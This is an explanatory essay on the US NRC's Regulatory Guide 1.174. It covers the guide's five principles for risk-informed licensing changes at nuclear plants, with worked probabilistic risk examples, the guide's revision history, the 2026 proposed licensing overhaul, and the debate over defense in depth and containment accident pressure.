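# Regulatory Guide 1.174: the NRC's five principles for changing a nuclear plant's licensing basis on risk grounds

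## What the guide is and why the NRC wrote it

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is a guidance document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. It covers cases where the company that holds a plant's operating license (the licensee) wants to change one of the plant's binding requirements and use an estimate of accident risk to show that the change is safe enough. For example, a licensee might ask to keep its reactor running for 14 days, instead of 3, while mechanics repair an emergency generator. The NRC issued the guide in July 1998 and has revised it three times. The latest version is Revision 3, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

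In the guide the NRC sets out five principles that a change should meet:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the licensee explicitly requests an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to harm.
3. The change keeps sufficient safety margins between the conditions the plant should reach and those at which something fails.
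4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the NRC's safety goals.
5. The licensee monitors the effect of the change afterwards.

Only the fourth principle depends on a risk estimate. Regulators therefore call decisions under the guide risk-informed, meaning the estimate is one input among several, rather than risk-based, which would mean it was the only input.

### The licensing basis

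Every US nuclear plant has its own licensing basis, the set of requirements and promises it must meet. It includes the NRC's regulations, any special conditions in the plant's license, and the technical specifications, which are operating rules such as the longest time a safety pump may be out of service. It also includes the commitments the licensee has made to the NRC and the final safety analysis report, in which the licensee describes the plant and calculates how it would behave in a set of specified accidents.

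Licensees can make many changes without NRC approval if they meet the conditions in 10 CFR 50.59 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the NRC's rules). The guide covers only the changes that need approval, mainly license amendments and exemptions.

Much of the licensing basis consists of deterministic requirements, which a plant must meet however low the estimated probability of the accidents they guard against. This approach dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, licensed the first commercial plants. Nobody then had the operating experience to estimate how often accidents would happen, so engineers chose a set of severe accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The designer had to show, with deliberately pessimistic calculations, that the plant would survive each of them even if one safety component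 failed at the same time.

More requirements followed as things went wrong. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, because their cables ran close together. The NRC responded with detailed fire protection rules.

An inspector can check compliance with deterministic rules without trusting anyone's estimate of how likely a rare event is. But the rules do not rank accidents by risk, so a pipe break that may never happen in the life of the whole US fleet can receive more attention than a power failure that happens somewhere most years. A licensee can spend heavily on equipment that hardly affects risk, while a dangerous combination of ordinary failures is missing from the designers' list of accidents.

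### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the events that could disrupt the plant, follow each one through the systems that might stop it, and estimate how often it would end in damage. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first full study of this kind for US reactors, which the NRC published in 1975. His team found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error mattered more than the large pipe break that had dominated reactor design. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

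The basic tool is the event tree. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a plant loses power from the grid once every 25 years on average, a frequency of 0.04 per year. Two emergency diesel generators should then start. If each fails 5% of the time, independently of the other, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Both can also fail from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, in what analysts call a common-cause failure. If that adds another 0.0025, the total probability that both fail is 0.005.

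If both diesels fail, a pump driven by the plant's own steam can still cool the core until its batteries run down. It fails 10% of the time. The last hope is that the crew restores power before the core overheats. With the pump running they have several hours and fail 10% of the time; without it they have about one hour and fail half the time. The tree has five paths:

| Diesels work? | Steam-driven pump works? | Power back in time? | Frequency per year | Outcome |
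|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | 0.04 × 0.995 = 0.0398 | Core safe |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.000162 | Core safe |
| No | Yes | No | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.000018 | Core damage |
| No | No | Yes | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00001 | Core safe |
| No | No | No | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00001 | Core damage |

The frequencies of the two core-damage paths add up to 0.000028 (2.8 × 10⁻⁵) per year, or about one accident in 36,000 years of operation. A real PRA contains thousands of such paths, starting from pipe breaks, fires, floods, earthquakes and many other events. The sum of their frequencies is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

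The same tree can be used to calculate the effect of a change. Suppose the licensee wants to take a diesel out of service for longer repairs, and the chance that neither diesel is available rises from 0.005 to 0.006 as a result. The total core-damage frequency then rises by 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, to 3.36 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This increase is the change's ΔCDF.

Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, because a thick containment building surrounds the reactor. Analysts therefore also calculate the large early release frequency (LERF). The NRC defines it as the total frequency of accidents that cause a rapid, unmitigated release of radioactive material before off-site emergency measures can take effect, so that people nearby could suffer early health effects. Typically, the containment breaks soon after the molten core gets through the reactor vessel, the operators failed to seal the containment,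 or the material bypasses it. If 5% of the core-damage accidents in the example ended this way, they would contribute 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year to LERF. ΔLERF is the increase in LERF that a change causes.

### The 1986 safety goals

Judging whether a frequency is tolerable requires a standard. In a policy statement of August 4, 1986, the NRC's commissioners set the acceptable risk from a nuclear plant at 0.1 percent of the other risks the public faces. There are two such goals, one for early deaths from an accident's radiation and one for later deaths from cancer. For instance, if a person's yearly chance of dying in some other kind of accident is 5 in 10,000, a nearby reactor should add no more than 5 in 10 million.

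Checking a plant directly against these goals is laborious because analysts have to model the wind, the local population and the evacuation as well as the reactor. The NRC permits this analysis, called a Level 3 PRA, but does not expect it. Instead, the guide uses CDF as a stand-in for the cancer goal and LERF as a stand-in for the early-death goal. It sets numerical limits for both, with separate limits for increases. This makes the method practical, but the numbers a licensee calculates measure the harm the commissioners had in mind only indirectly.

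### From the 1995 policy statement to Revision 3

For about two decades after Rasmussen's study, PRA had no settled place in decisions about individual plants. On August 16, 1995, the commissioners adopted a policy that gave it one. NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice announcing the finished guide, reprinted the policy. Under the policy, NRC staff should use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allow, and as a complement to the deterministic approach. They should use it to remove unnecessary conservatism from requirements and, where appropriate, to support new ones. Analyses should be realistic, and the supporting data should be open to the public. Existing rules would stay binding until the NRC revised them.

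The commissioners expected the policy to improve safety decisions, make more efficient use of the agency's resources and reduce unnecessary burden on licensees. They ranked safety first, but the policy also encouraged relaxing requirements, and plant owners took a close interest in how the staff would carry it out.

The staff published draft guides in June 1997, held a workshop that August and received about 40 sets of written comments. The commenters included eighteen electric utilities and the owners' groups for all four US reactor designers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, praised the drafts as a milestone but worried about the numerical limits, the treatment of uncertainty, the standard of PRA required and the cost of applying. Other commenters called the CDF limit overly conservative and the paperwork excessive.

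The NRC made some concessions. It created a category of very small risk increases that need less analysis, cut the list of documents to submit, and dropped a reference to a draft PRA standard that many commenters thought too demanding. It kept the CDF limit. On cost, it replied that only experience would show whether applications were worth the effort.

The three revisions since then have left the five principles almost unchanged:

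- In Revision 1 (November 2002), the NRC added that it may request a risk analysis, even from a licensee that has offered none, when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or a much greater chance of a known one.
- In Revision 2 (May 2011), the NRC tied the guide to two companion documents, one on whether a PRA is technically adequate and one on how to treat its uncertainties.
- In Revision 3 (January 2018), the NRC greatly expanded the guidance on defense in depth, so that licensees and reviewers would interpret it consistently.

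Revision 3 still appears to be current in December 2026. It is the latest version listed on the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* page, which was last updated on February 18, 2026, and there is no sign of a Revision 4 since.

The regulations around the guide are changing faster. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its rules wholesale. On July 1 the NRC (2026) proposed a large package of changes, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Two of its provisions cover matters close to the guide's subject. One would let licensees use risk numbers under 10 CFR 50.59 to show that a change they want to make without NRC approval increases risk no more than minimally. The other, a new section 50.220, would let them propose risk-informed criteria as alternatives to existing prescriptive requirements.

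Marlin (2026) wrote in *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, a post on a nuclear workers' forum, that a final rule was expected in December. In September, gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC had proposed a further overhaul that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. If the July provisions take effect, some changes that now need an amendment or an exemption, and so fall under the guide, may go through a different process.

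### Voluntary, with the burden on the licensee

The NRC publishes regulatory guides to tell licensees which methods its staff will accept. The guides are not regulations, and the NRC states in them that "compliance with them is not required." A licensee may use a different method if the result supports the findings the NRC must make before it grants a license or an amendment. A licensee may also leave risk out of its request entirely. The NRC explained in the original guide that staff would then use traditional engineering methods to decide whether to approve the request. When it issued Revision 3, the NRC added that it had no current intention of imposing the new text on plants that already held licenses.

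In practice, the guide probably carries more weight than its legal status suggests. A licensee that submits risk information should address all five principles, including those that don't involve probability. The burden of proof is also on the licensee, which must justify that its risk assessment approach, methods and data suit the decision. The NRC does not have to show that the old requirement is still needed. A licensee that follows the guide knows in advance what test its request must meet, while one that invents its own method must persuade the staff that the method is sound before they consider the change itself.

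### Why the NRC allows only small increases

In the guide, the NRC adopts "a more restrictive policy that would permit only small increases in risk," and only where enough defense in depth and safety margin remain. Every version also describes a more generous policy that the NRC rejected. Most plants have more than adequate protection, the level of safety that the agency must reasonably assure regardless of cost. Under the rejected policy, the NRC could have let licensees remove any of this extra protection that did little to reduce risk or cost more than its safety benefit justified.

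The example above shows how much the two policies differ. Suppose the licensee wanted to remove the steam-driven pump permanently. Whenever both diesels failed, the crew would have one hour to restore power, and core damage would follow half the time. Its frequency would rise from 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁴ per year. Under the generous policy, the NRC might accept this if it judged that the plant still gave adequate protection and that the pump cost more than it was worth. Under the guide, the request would fail on the size of the increase alone, which is well above what the NRC counts as small. It would very likely fail on defense in depth too, since the pump is the only cooling in the example that works without the diesels or the grid.

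The NRC gives two reasons for its choice. The first is that a PRA accounts only for the uncertainties that analysts have put into the model, so the rest need separate treatment. This was the NRC's answer to some commenters who had argued in 1997 that a PRA accounts for uncertainty by its nature. The second is that the NRC has never expressed adequate protection as a single number, so a licensee cutting down to the minimum could not tell from its PRA when to stop.

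The second reason is that new safety issues keep emerging in design, construction and operation, even in a mature industry. Before the Browns Ferry fire, for example, an analyst who treated the plant's backup systems as independent would have wrongly calculated a comfortably low risk. A plant with more than the minimum protection can stay above the minimum while its owner fixes a problem like that, but a plant with only the minimum would have been below it since well before the problem was found. The NRC concludes that reactors should routinely operate at "a prudent margin above adequate protection."

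The industry had reason to worry that the policy would keep money tied up in requirements of little value when it could reduce risk more elsewhere. A PRA can also overstate or understate risk, so uncertainty alone does not justify keeping every existing requirement. The NRC's partial answer is that licensees should use the same analysis to find where requirements ought to be stricter, as well as to remove the ones they dislike. But this is an expectation in a voluntary document, and licensees have a financial reason to look harder for requirements to drop than for requirements to add.

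I find the second reason the stronger of the two.

A stricter risk limit could in principle compensate for uncertainty in a risk estimate, but not for a hazard that nobody has thought of, because the estimate omits it. The only protection against such a hazard is equipment and safety margin that seem unnecessary based on the calculation.

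## Defining the change and checking it against the regulations

In the guide, the NRC divides the licensee's work into four elements: define the change, analyze it, plan how to carry it out and monitor it, and submit the request. The licensee need not follow this order strictly, because the analysis often shows that it should redefine the change. Element 1, the definition, needs hardly any calculation, but it settles whether the change meets the first principle, compliance with the regulations, because the licensee must identify which regulations the change affects before it can check compliance.

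### What the licensee lists

The NRC expects the licensee to identify every part of the licensing basis that the change may affect, and then all the equipment, procedures and activities involved. The licensee should consider why each requirement was included. It should also gather the relevant engineering studies, operating data and PRA results, and check whether its PRA can model the change or needs to be improved first.

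For the licensee that wants 14 days instead of 3 to repair a diesel generator, the lists might begin like this:

- Requirements: the technical specification with the 3-day limit, the description of emergency power in the safety analysis report, and 10 CFR 50.63, under which the plant must withstand a loss of all alternating-current power for a set time.
- Equipment and procedures: both diesels and their fuel, the batteries, the steam-driven pump, and the crew's instructions for restoring power.
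- Original reason: with one diesel in pieces, a single further failure would leave the plant without emergency power if the grid went down. The limit keeps that period short.
- Data: how often the diesels have failed to start, how long past repairs took, how often the local grid fails, and how the PRA treats repair time.

The licensee then describes the change and explains how it serves the aims of the 1995 policy. The benefits may include savings in money and staff time, or lower radiation doses to workers. If the change increases risk, the benefits should be in proportion to the increase.

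### Why the original reason matters

The original reason for a requirement is the easiest item to skip. A licensee usually starts with a requirement that costs money and uses its PRA to estimate what would happen without it. If the requirement guards against something the PRA leaves out, the PRA will show no effect from removing it, and the requirement will look worthless. The reason for it may be in a rulemaking notice from decades ago.

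A 2022 request shows how this could go wrong. 10 CFR 50.62 concerns accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down after a fairly ordinary event, such as the loss of the main feedwater pumps. Among other things, the rule requires a system for starting the backup feedwater pumps that is separate from the normal protection electronics and built differently. One licensee wanted to retire this system because it was unreliable and the vendor no longer supported it. *Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations*, by Zoulis (2022) of the NRC staff, describes the review. The NRC's own plant risk models did not credit the system, so an analyst who used them unchanged would have calculated that retiring it added zero risk.

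That zero would have been meaningless because the model left out the situation that calls for a differently built system, in which one shared fault disables both the signal that shuts down the reactor and the signal that starts the backup pumps. The staff therefore added it, assuming that the normal shutdown system and the automatic pump signal had both failed, that the second shutdown system had worked, and that the operators then failed to start the pumps by hand. The result was about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ core-damage accidents per year, or one in 12 billion years. Nobody can verify a number that small, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to matter. The licensee was right that the system hardly affected risk, but showing this required a model of the accident behind the rule. The NRC granted the exemption.

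### Choosing the route

There are three main routes for a change:

| Route | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | The change alters the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis report, but no technical specification, and meets none of eight criteria | The licensee |
| License amendment (10 CFR 50.90 and 50.92) | The change alters the license or technical specifications, or meets one of the eight criteria | The NRC |
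| Exemption (10 CFR 50.12) | The change would conflict with a regulation | The NRC |

The eight criteria in 50.59 identify changes that are too significant for the licensee to approve alone. A change meets a criterion if it causes more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. A change also meets a criterion if it could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result, exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or departs from the calculation methods in the safety analysis report.

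The licensee should work through the table from the bottom. If the change conflicts with a regulation, it needs an exemption, however minor it is. If not, the licensee should check the license and technical specifications, and only then the eight criteria. The longer diesel repair needs an amendment because the 3-day limit is a technical specification. Retiring the feedwater system needed an exemption. Some changes need both an exemption and an amendment, for example when equipment that a regulation requires also appears in the technical specifications.

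An application for an amendment must fully describe the change, and the NRC judges it by the same considerations as an initial license, as far as they apply. The NRC also decides whether the amendment involves a significant hazard, meaning a significant increase in the probability or consequences of a known accident, a new kind of accident, or a significant loss of safety margin. If it doesn't, the NRC can issue the amendment before completing any hearing requested by members of the public.

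### What Principle 1 forbids

Under Principle 1, a licensee may not use a low risk estimate as permission to break a rule. If the licensee in the feedwater case had simply switched the system off, it would have violated 50.62, even with a risk estimate of 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per year. Likewise, a licensee that discovers its plant has been out of compliance for years can't use its PRA to declare the problem closed.

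Principle 1 makes an exception for a change that is explicitly tied to an exemption request, but the request must meet its own legal test. Under 50.12, an exemption must be lawful, present no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defense and security. There must also be special circumstances, such as when applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose or is not necessary to achieve it, or when compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule. Even with an exemption, the change must still satisfy the other four principles.

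The underlying-purpose test also gives the licensee a practical reason to learn why a rule exists, since otherwise it can hardly argue that the plant achieves the same purpose in another way. A good risk analysis can provide much of the support for that argument, so Principle 1 is weaker than an absolute ban. It mainly makes the licensee identify the rule it wants to be exempt from and get a decision from the NRC.

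### Combining several changes in one request

A licensee may bundle several changes and ask the NRC to judge their net effect on risk. If every change in the bundle reduces risk, a qualitative analysis may be enough. If any increases risk, the licensee must quantify each change's contribution and address its uncertainty.

The NRC limits these combined change requests because a licensee could otherwise use an unrelated improvement to justify a dangerous change. The combined changes should not increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, turn minor sequences into significant ones, or create significant new ones. The licensee also should not offset a higher risk from more likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The changes should normally be related, such as by affecting the same system or safety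 function, but the NRC does not rule out unrelated ones.

A bundle of changes can pass on net risk and still fail, as in this example, again with invented numbers. The licensee wants to allow much longer diesel repairs, which would raise the chance that neither diesel is available from 0.005 to 0.0075. In return, it offers to brace its electrical cabinets against a strong earthquake, which it expects once in 5,000 years. The bracing would cut the chance of core damage in such an earthquake from 10% to 2%.

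| Cause of core damage | Frequency per year before | Frequency per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Earthquake | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The bundle lowers the total risk slightly, but it adds to the risk from grid failures, which are already the plant's largest contributor. Their share of the total would rise from 58% to 91%. A grid failure happens every 25 years, while nobody at the plant is likely to see the strong earthquake that the bracing protects against. The longer repairs are certain to happen, but the estimate for earthquakes is much less certain than the one for grid failures, because the plant has no experience of earthquakes. If the strong earthquake is half as frequent as the licensee thinks, the bracing saves only 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the bundle increases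 risk by 0.6 × 10⁻⁵.

A better offer would be a third generator of a different make with its own fuel. If that generator worked 80% of the time, the chance of having no emergency power would be 0.0075 × 0.2 = 0.0015, and the frequency of core damage after grid failures would fall to 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The third generator would reduce the risk of the same accident that the longer repairs make more likely. If the licensee wanted to remove it ten years later, it would have to address whether the original bundle of changes was still acceptable.

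### Requirements that ought to be stricter

As part of Element 1, the licensee should also identify parts of the plant's design or operation that need improving, and reflect the improvements in its licensing basis. A PRA is well suited to this because it shows which equipment, such as pumps, has the most effect on risk as well as which has little.

How often licensees do this is unclear, and the NRC does not seem to publish a count. A count of requests would also miss many improvements, because a licensee that finds a weakness can often fix it under 50.59 without asking for a stricter requirement. Licensees have a reason to prefer that route, because they need the NRC's permission to undo an improvement once it is a license condition.

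The NRC can impose new requirements, but under its backfitting rule, 10 CFR 50.109, it must usually show that a new requirement would increase protection substantially and enough to justify the cost. If it can't show this, it relies on licensees to volunteer improvements. I expect few to do so unless the improvement helps offset the added risk of another change in a combined request.

### A faster review, and a separate path for new reactors

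The NRC has put more visible effort into speeding up relaxations. In January 2021 it approved the Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations, which licensees can use to defer or eliminate compliance issues that have minimal safety impact. The licensee still requests an exemption or an amendment, but the NRC shortens its review.

First, a panel of the licensee's experts classifies the issue using NRC guidelines and considers whether any measures are needed to manage the remaining risk. When the request arrives, NRC engineers decide whether they have a technical objection to the shortened review. If they have none, a qualified reviewer completes it.

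At first, the NRC admitted plants to the process only if they had shown they had a robust PRA and expert panel by winning approval for other risk-informed programs. According to Zoulis, only 27 of the 93 operating units had the necessary approvals in early 2022. In June 2021, the NRC had already begun to admit plants with an approved program for setting test intervals, which every operating unit had, provided they also resolved most outside criticisms of their PRAs and dealt with hazards such as fires. The staff originally excluded technical specifications because they reasoned that nothing in them could be of low safety significance, but they changed their minds and extended the process to them in mid-2022.

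The feedwater exemption was the first to go through. The licensee applied on January 14, 2022, and the NRC approved the request on March 23. The review took less than 10 weeks, within the NRC's goal of 13, and Zoulis reported that it required significantly fewer staff hours than similar reviews. Those 10 weeks somewhat understate the length of the process, because meetings about the request had begun the previous September and NRC staff had sat in on the licensee's panel in October. Although the risk was so low, the staff argued at length about how much defense in depth the plant still needed.

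Many designers of new reactors not cooled by ordinary water are building their licensing basis largely from a PRA, and the criteria in 50.59 may not fit such a basis. In June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261 (announced in *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, 2026), which endorses an industry method for deciding which changes these plants may make without prior NRC approval. A plant licensed under the older regulations must still request an exemption from 50.59 to use the method. The guide does not affect existing plants, which are all water-cooled.

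### What the 2026 proposal would change

The NRC's proposed rewrite of Parts 50 and 52, its reactor licensing regulations, would affect existing plants much more. The agency published it on July 16 with a 45-day comment period, and it still appears to be only a proposal as of early December 2026. On October 22 the NRC finalized a much narrower rule on reusing data from government demonstration reactors (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, called that rule the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under Executive Order 14300. The routes described above remain in force until the NRC finalizes the rewrite.

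The proposal would change 50.59 in two ways. First, it would let licensees use risk numbers to show that an increase is minimal, reversing a choice the NRC made when it last overhauled the rule, in 1999. A new paragraph (e) would allow this for two of the eight criteria, accident frequency and equipment malfunctions. The NRC explains that the PRA would have to cover the change fully, and that the agency must have accepted the PRA in an earlier application. Paragraph (e) ends, "The change must also maintain defense-in-depth and safety margins."

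ΔCDF would have to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year and ΔLERF below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, half of Regulatory Guide 1.174's thresholds for a very small increase. In the diesel example, the chance of having neither diesel could then rise only from 0.5% to about 0.509%. The longer repair time would need an amendment anyway, because it changes a technical specification.

The second change concerns calculation methods. Today a licensee generally needs an amendment to replace a method in its safety analysis report with one that gives less cautious results, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposal, the licensee could switch without an amendment if the new method passed testing under the licensee's NRC-approved program. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages licensees from adopting better models. However, old methods often contain deliberately pessimistic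 assumptions, and a more accurate method can use up some of the margin they provide even if the plant itself doesn't change.

Other provisions would count more departures from today's rules as compliance, so more changes would satisfy Principle 1 even if its wording stayed the same. The NRC could approve alternative criteria under the new section 50.220 without an exemption. Licensees could also justify departures from the general design criteria, the NRC's basic design rules, within an ordinary application. The NRC would still review these requests, but licensees would no longer have to show the special circumstances that 50.12 requires.

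The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026), the expert panel that advises the commissioners, supported the package overall in its July 24 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. But it warned that rules written so broadly and quickly might contradict each other, and that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses.

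The committee's most specific concern was about 50.59. The draft guidance has detailed tests for the PRA and the risk numbers, but for defense in depth and safety margins the licensee has to provide little more than documentation and justification. Judgments about those two are largely qualitative, and at present NRC staff check them when reviewing a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174. If the licensee approves the change itself, nobody outside the company checks them beforehand. The committee recommended that the NRC concentrate on these judgments in its early audits and inspections, and adjust the guidance if needed. That would help with later changes, but licensees would already have made the changes being inspected.

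## Testing defense in depth and safety margins

In Element 2, the engineering analysis, the licensee has to show that the change meets Principles 2, 3 and 4. The licensee tests the change against Principles 2 (defense in depth) and 3 (safety margins) mainly by engineering judgment, because both protect against what the risk calculation may miss.

### The four layers

In the guide, the NRC divides a plant's defense in depth into four layers:

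1. Robust design: the plant can survive hazards such as earthquakes, and few things go wrong that could start an accident.
2. Prevention of core damage: if something does go wrong, safety systems keep the core cool. The diesels and the steam-driven pump in the earlier example belong here.
3. Containment: if the core melts, the containment building and its sprays and coolers hold in the radioactive material.
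4. Protection of the public: if material escapes, few people live nearby, and the authorities can shelter or evacuate them.

The NRC presumes that the plant already has adequate defense in depth, unless it is out of compliance or new information shows that its licensing basis is deficient. The licensee therefore only has to show that the change would not significantly weaken any of these layers. For example, a plant with two diesel generators need not add a third to get approval for an unrelated change. The licensee may also rearrange its defenses, as long as the result is still consistent with the defense-in-depth philosophy.

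Under a second rule, the licensee may use PRA results to support a finding that the layers of defense remain in balance, but the results "should not be the only basis" for that finding.

The plant in the earlier example shows why. Its CDF is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year and its LERF is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the licensee installs better pumps and generators that cut CDF by a factor of 20, to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and then removes the containment building. Even if every core-damage accident now caused a large early release, LERF would still be 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and CDF would be far lower than before. But the third layer would be gone, and any accident missing from the PRA would release its radioactive material directly into the air.

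### The seven considerations

The NRC lists seven considerations for deciding whether a change weakens the layers of defense. The final guide has few concrete examples, but a draft the NRC published in May 2012 has thirteen. The examples below for considerations 2 to 7 come from that draft, and the example for consideration 1 is invented.

| Consideration | Question for the licensee | What counts as failing | Example of a change that could fail |
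|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Balance among the layers | Does any layer become much less effective? | A layer no longer gives an acceptable level of defense | Removing the containment because core damage has become rare |
| 2. No overreliance on procedures | Do staff now do what equipment did? | A procedure replaces a safety system, or a lapse in the procedure could disable one | Replacing fire doors with an employee who watches for fires |
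| 3. Redundancy, independence and diversity | Do the backups still match how often the plant needs them, what happens if they fail, and how uncertain both are? | Losing a backup significantly increases risk | Permanently removing one of two sets of safety equipment |
| 4. Common-cause failure | Could one cause now disable several components? | The change adds a shared cause with no defense against it, or weakens an existing defense | Putting a new grease in every motor-operated valve at once |
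| 5. Multiple barriers | Are the barriers around the fuel more likely to fail, separately or together? | Failure becomes significantly more likely, or a new event threatens several barriers | Making the pumps that protect the fuel depend on pressure in the containment |
| 6. Human error | Does the change add important human actions, or make mistakes more likely? | The licensee can't show that staff will perform a new action reliably, or errors become much more likely | Loading spent fuel in a way that lets one mistake start a chain reaction |
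| 7. Intent of the design criteria | Does the plant still achieve what its basic design rules are for? | The change compromises that intent enough to weaken a layer significantly | Ending inspections of the reactor vessel's welds because a rupture is so unlikely |

In the third consideration, redundancy means having duplicate equipment. Independence means the duplicates do not rely on the same supports, such as one power cable. Diversity means they work differently or come from different manufacturers, which makes them less likely to share a fault.

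The licensee should address all seven considerations, even if only to explain briefly why one does not apply. The first is the overall aim, the next five are ways a layer can weaken, and the last is a check for anything missed.

Many of the failing examples could pass in a milder form. A fire watch might be acceptable until the next refueling. The licensee could put the new grease in one set of valves and wait for operating experience before using it in the other. It might justify inspecting the vessel welds every 20 years instead of every 10 if it had good technical evidence and an industry-wide monitoring program. Ending the inspections would be much harder to defend, because the plant has no system that can cope with a ruptured vessel.

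The request for 14-day diesel repairs is a closer case. It weakens the second layer but does not directly affect the first, third or fourth. Averaged over the year, the chance that neither diesel is available rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%. During a repair, though, the plant has one diesel, which fails about 5% of the time, so the chance of no emergency power is about ten times normal. The technical specifications already allow temporary conditions like this for short periods, so the NRC does not mean the third consideration to rule them out, but the licensee has to justify the longer exposure.

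The licensee could compensate for the diesel under repair by bringing in a temporary generator and forbidding work on the other diesel. Under the second consideration, the generator is the better measure because it is hardware, while the ban is a procedure. The licensee should also check for common causes of failure. For example, both diesels could fail together if the same mechanics later install the same faulty part in the second one.

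### The dispute over containment pressure

Until 2018, the guide stated each consideration in only one line. In Revision 2 (2011), the fifth was "Independence of barriers is not degraded." An argument about how literally to take that line led to the 2018 rewrite.

After a large pipe break, pumps draw hot water from the bottom of the containment and send it back to cool the core. If the pressure at a pump's inlet is too low, vapor bubbles form in the water (cavitation) and the pump may stop working properly. Steam and heated gas from the accident raise the pressure inside the containment, which helps prevent this. A licensee that counts on this extra pressure in its safety analysis is said to take credit for containment accident pressure.

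Suppose a pump needs pressure equal to 20 feet of water. The hot water provides only 17 feet on its own, but pressure in the containment during the accident adds 8, for a total of 25, so the pump works. If the containment leaks and more than 5 of those 8 feet are lost, the pump starts to cavitate. The core may then overheat and damage the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, so one failure could defeat both the containment and the cladding.

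Borchardt (2011) recounted the history for the commissioners in an NRC staff paper, *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System*. In 1970, on the advice of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency recommended that analysts use only the pressure present before the accident. It did not impose this on plants that already had licenses, and it approved exceptions over the years. By 2011, 79 of the 104 operating reactors did not meet the 1970 position. The disagreement became urgent when licensees applied to raise their reactors' power, because higher power makes the water hotter and the pumps more dependent on the extra pressure. Two of these applications were on hold.

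The committee argued that the credit was "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions." It wanted licensees to show first that they could not practically avoid the credit by changing their equipment. They would then provide a risk analysis of their own plant, including fires, earthquakes and operator errors, to show that the added risk was small.

The staff agreed that the credit could reduce defense in depth but disagreed that this made it unacceptable. According to Borchardt, no regulation required the barriers to be independent, and emergency cooling already depended on the containment to hold the water. Licensees regularly tested containments for leaks, and the pumps could tolerate some cavitation. A staff risk analysis of one older reactor type had found a very small increase in risk. The staff also objected to judging whether a licensee could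 have reached its goal another way, because their job was to decide whether the proposal was safe.

The committee had a good reply to the staff's risk analysis, which left out earthquakes, fires and operator actions that could affect the pressure. But the staff could not demand better analyses at will, because the power applications were not risk-informed. For such applications, NRC policy allowed the staff to require risk information only in special circumstances that cast doubt on adequate protection.

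The commissioners sided with the staff by four votes to one on March 15, 2011. Their reasons are in the voting record, the NRC's *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System* (2011). Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented in favor of the committee's approach. Commissioner William Magwood voted with the majority but asked for more research, because the agency had never comprehensively assessed the risk of leaks from older containments of this kind.

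Commissioner George Apostolakis wrote the most influential opinion. He pointed out that the NRC's definition of defense in depth refers to "successive compensatory measures" but does not require them to be independent. The guide used the word "philosophy" because the staff and the committee had recognized that the NRC might approve some changes that weakened existing defenses. He thought the essence of defense in depth was a reasonable balance among the layers, while the committee seemed to think it was the independence of the barriers. He conceded that reasonable people could disagree about whether the credit upset the balance.

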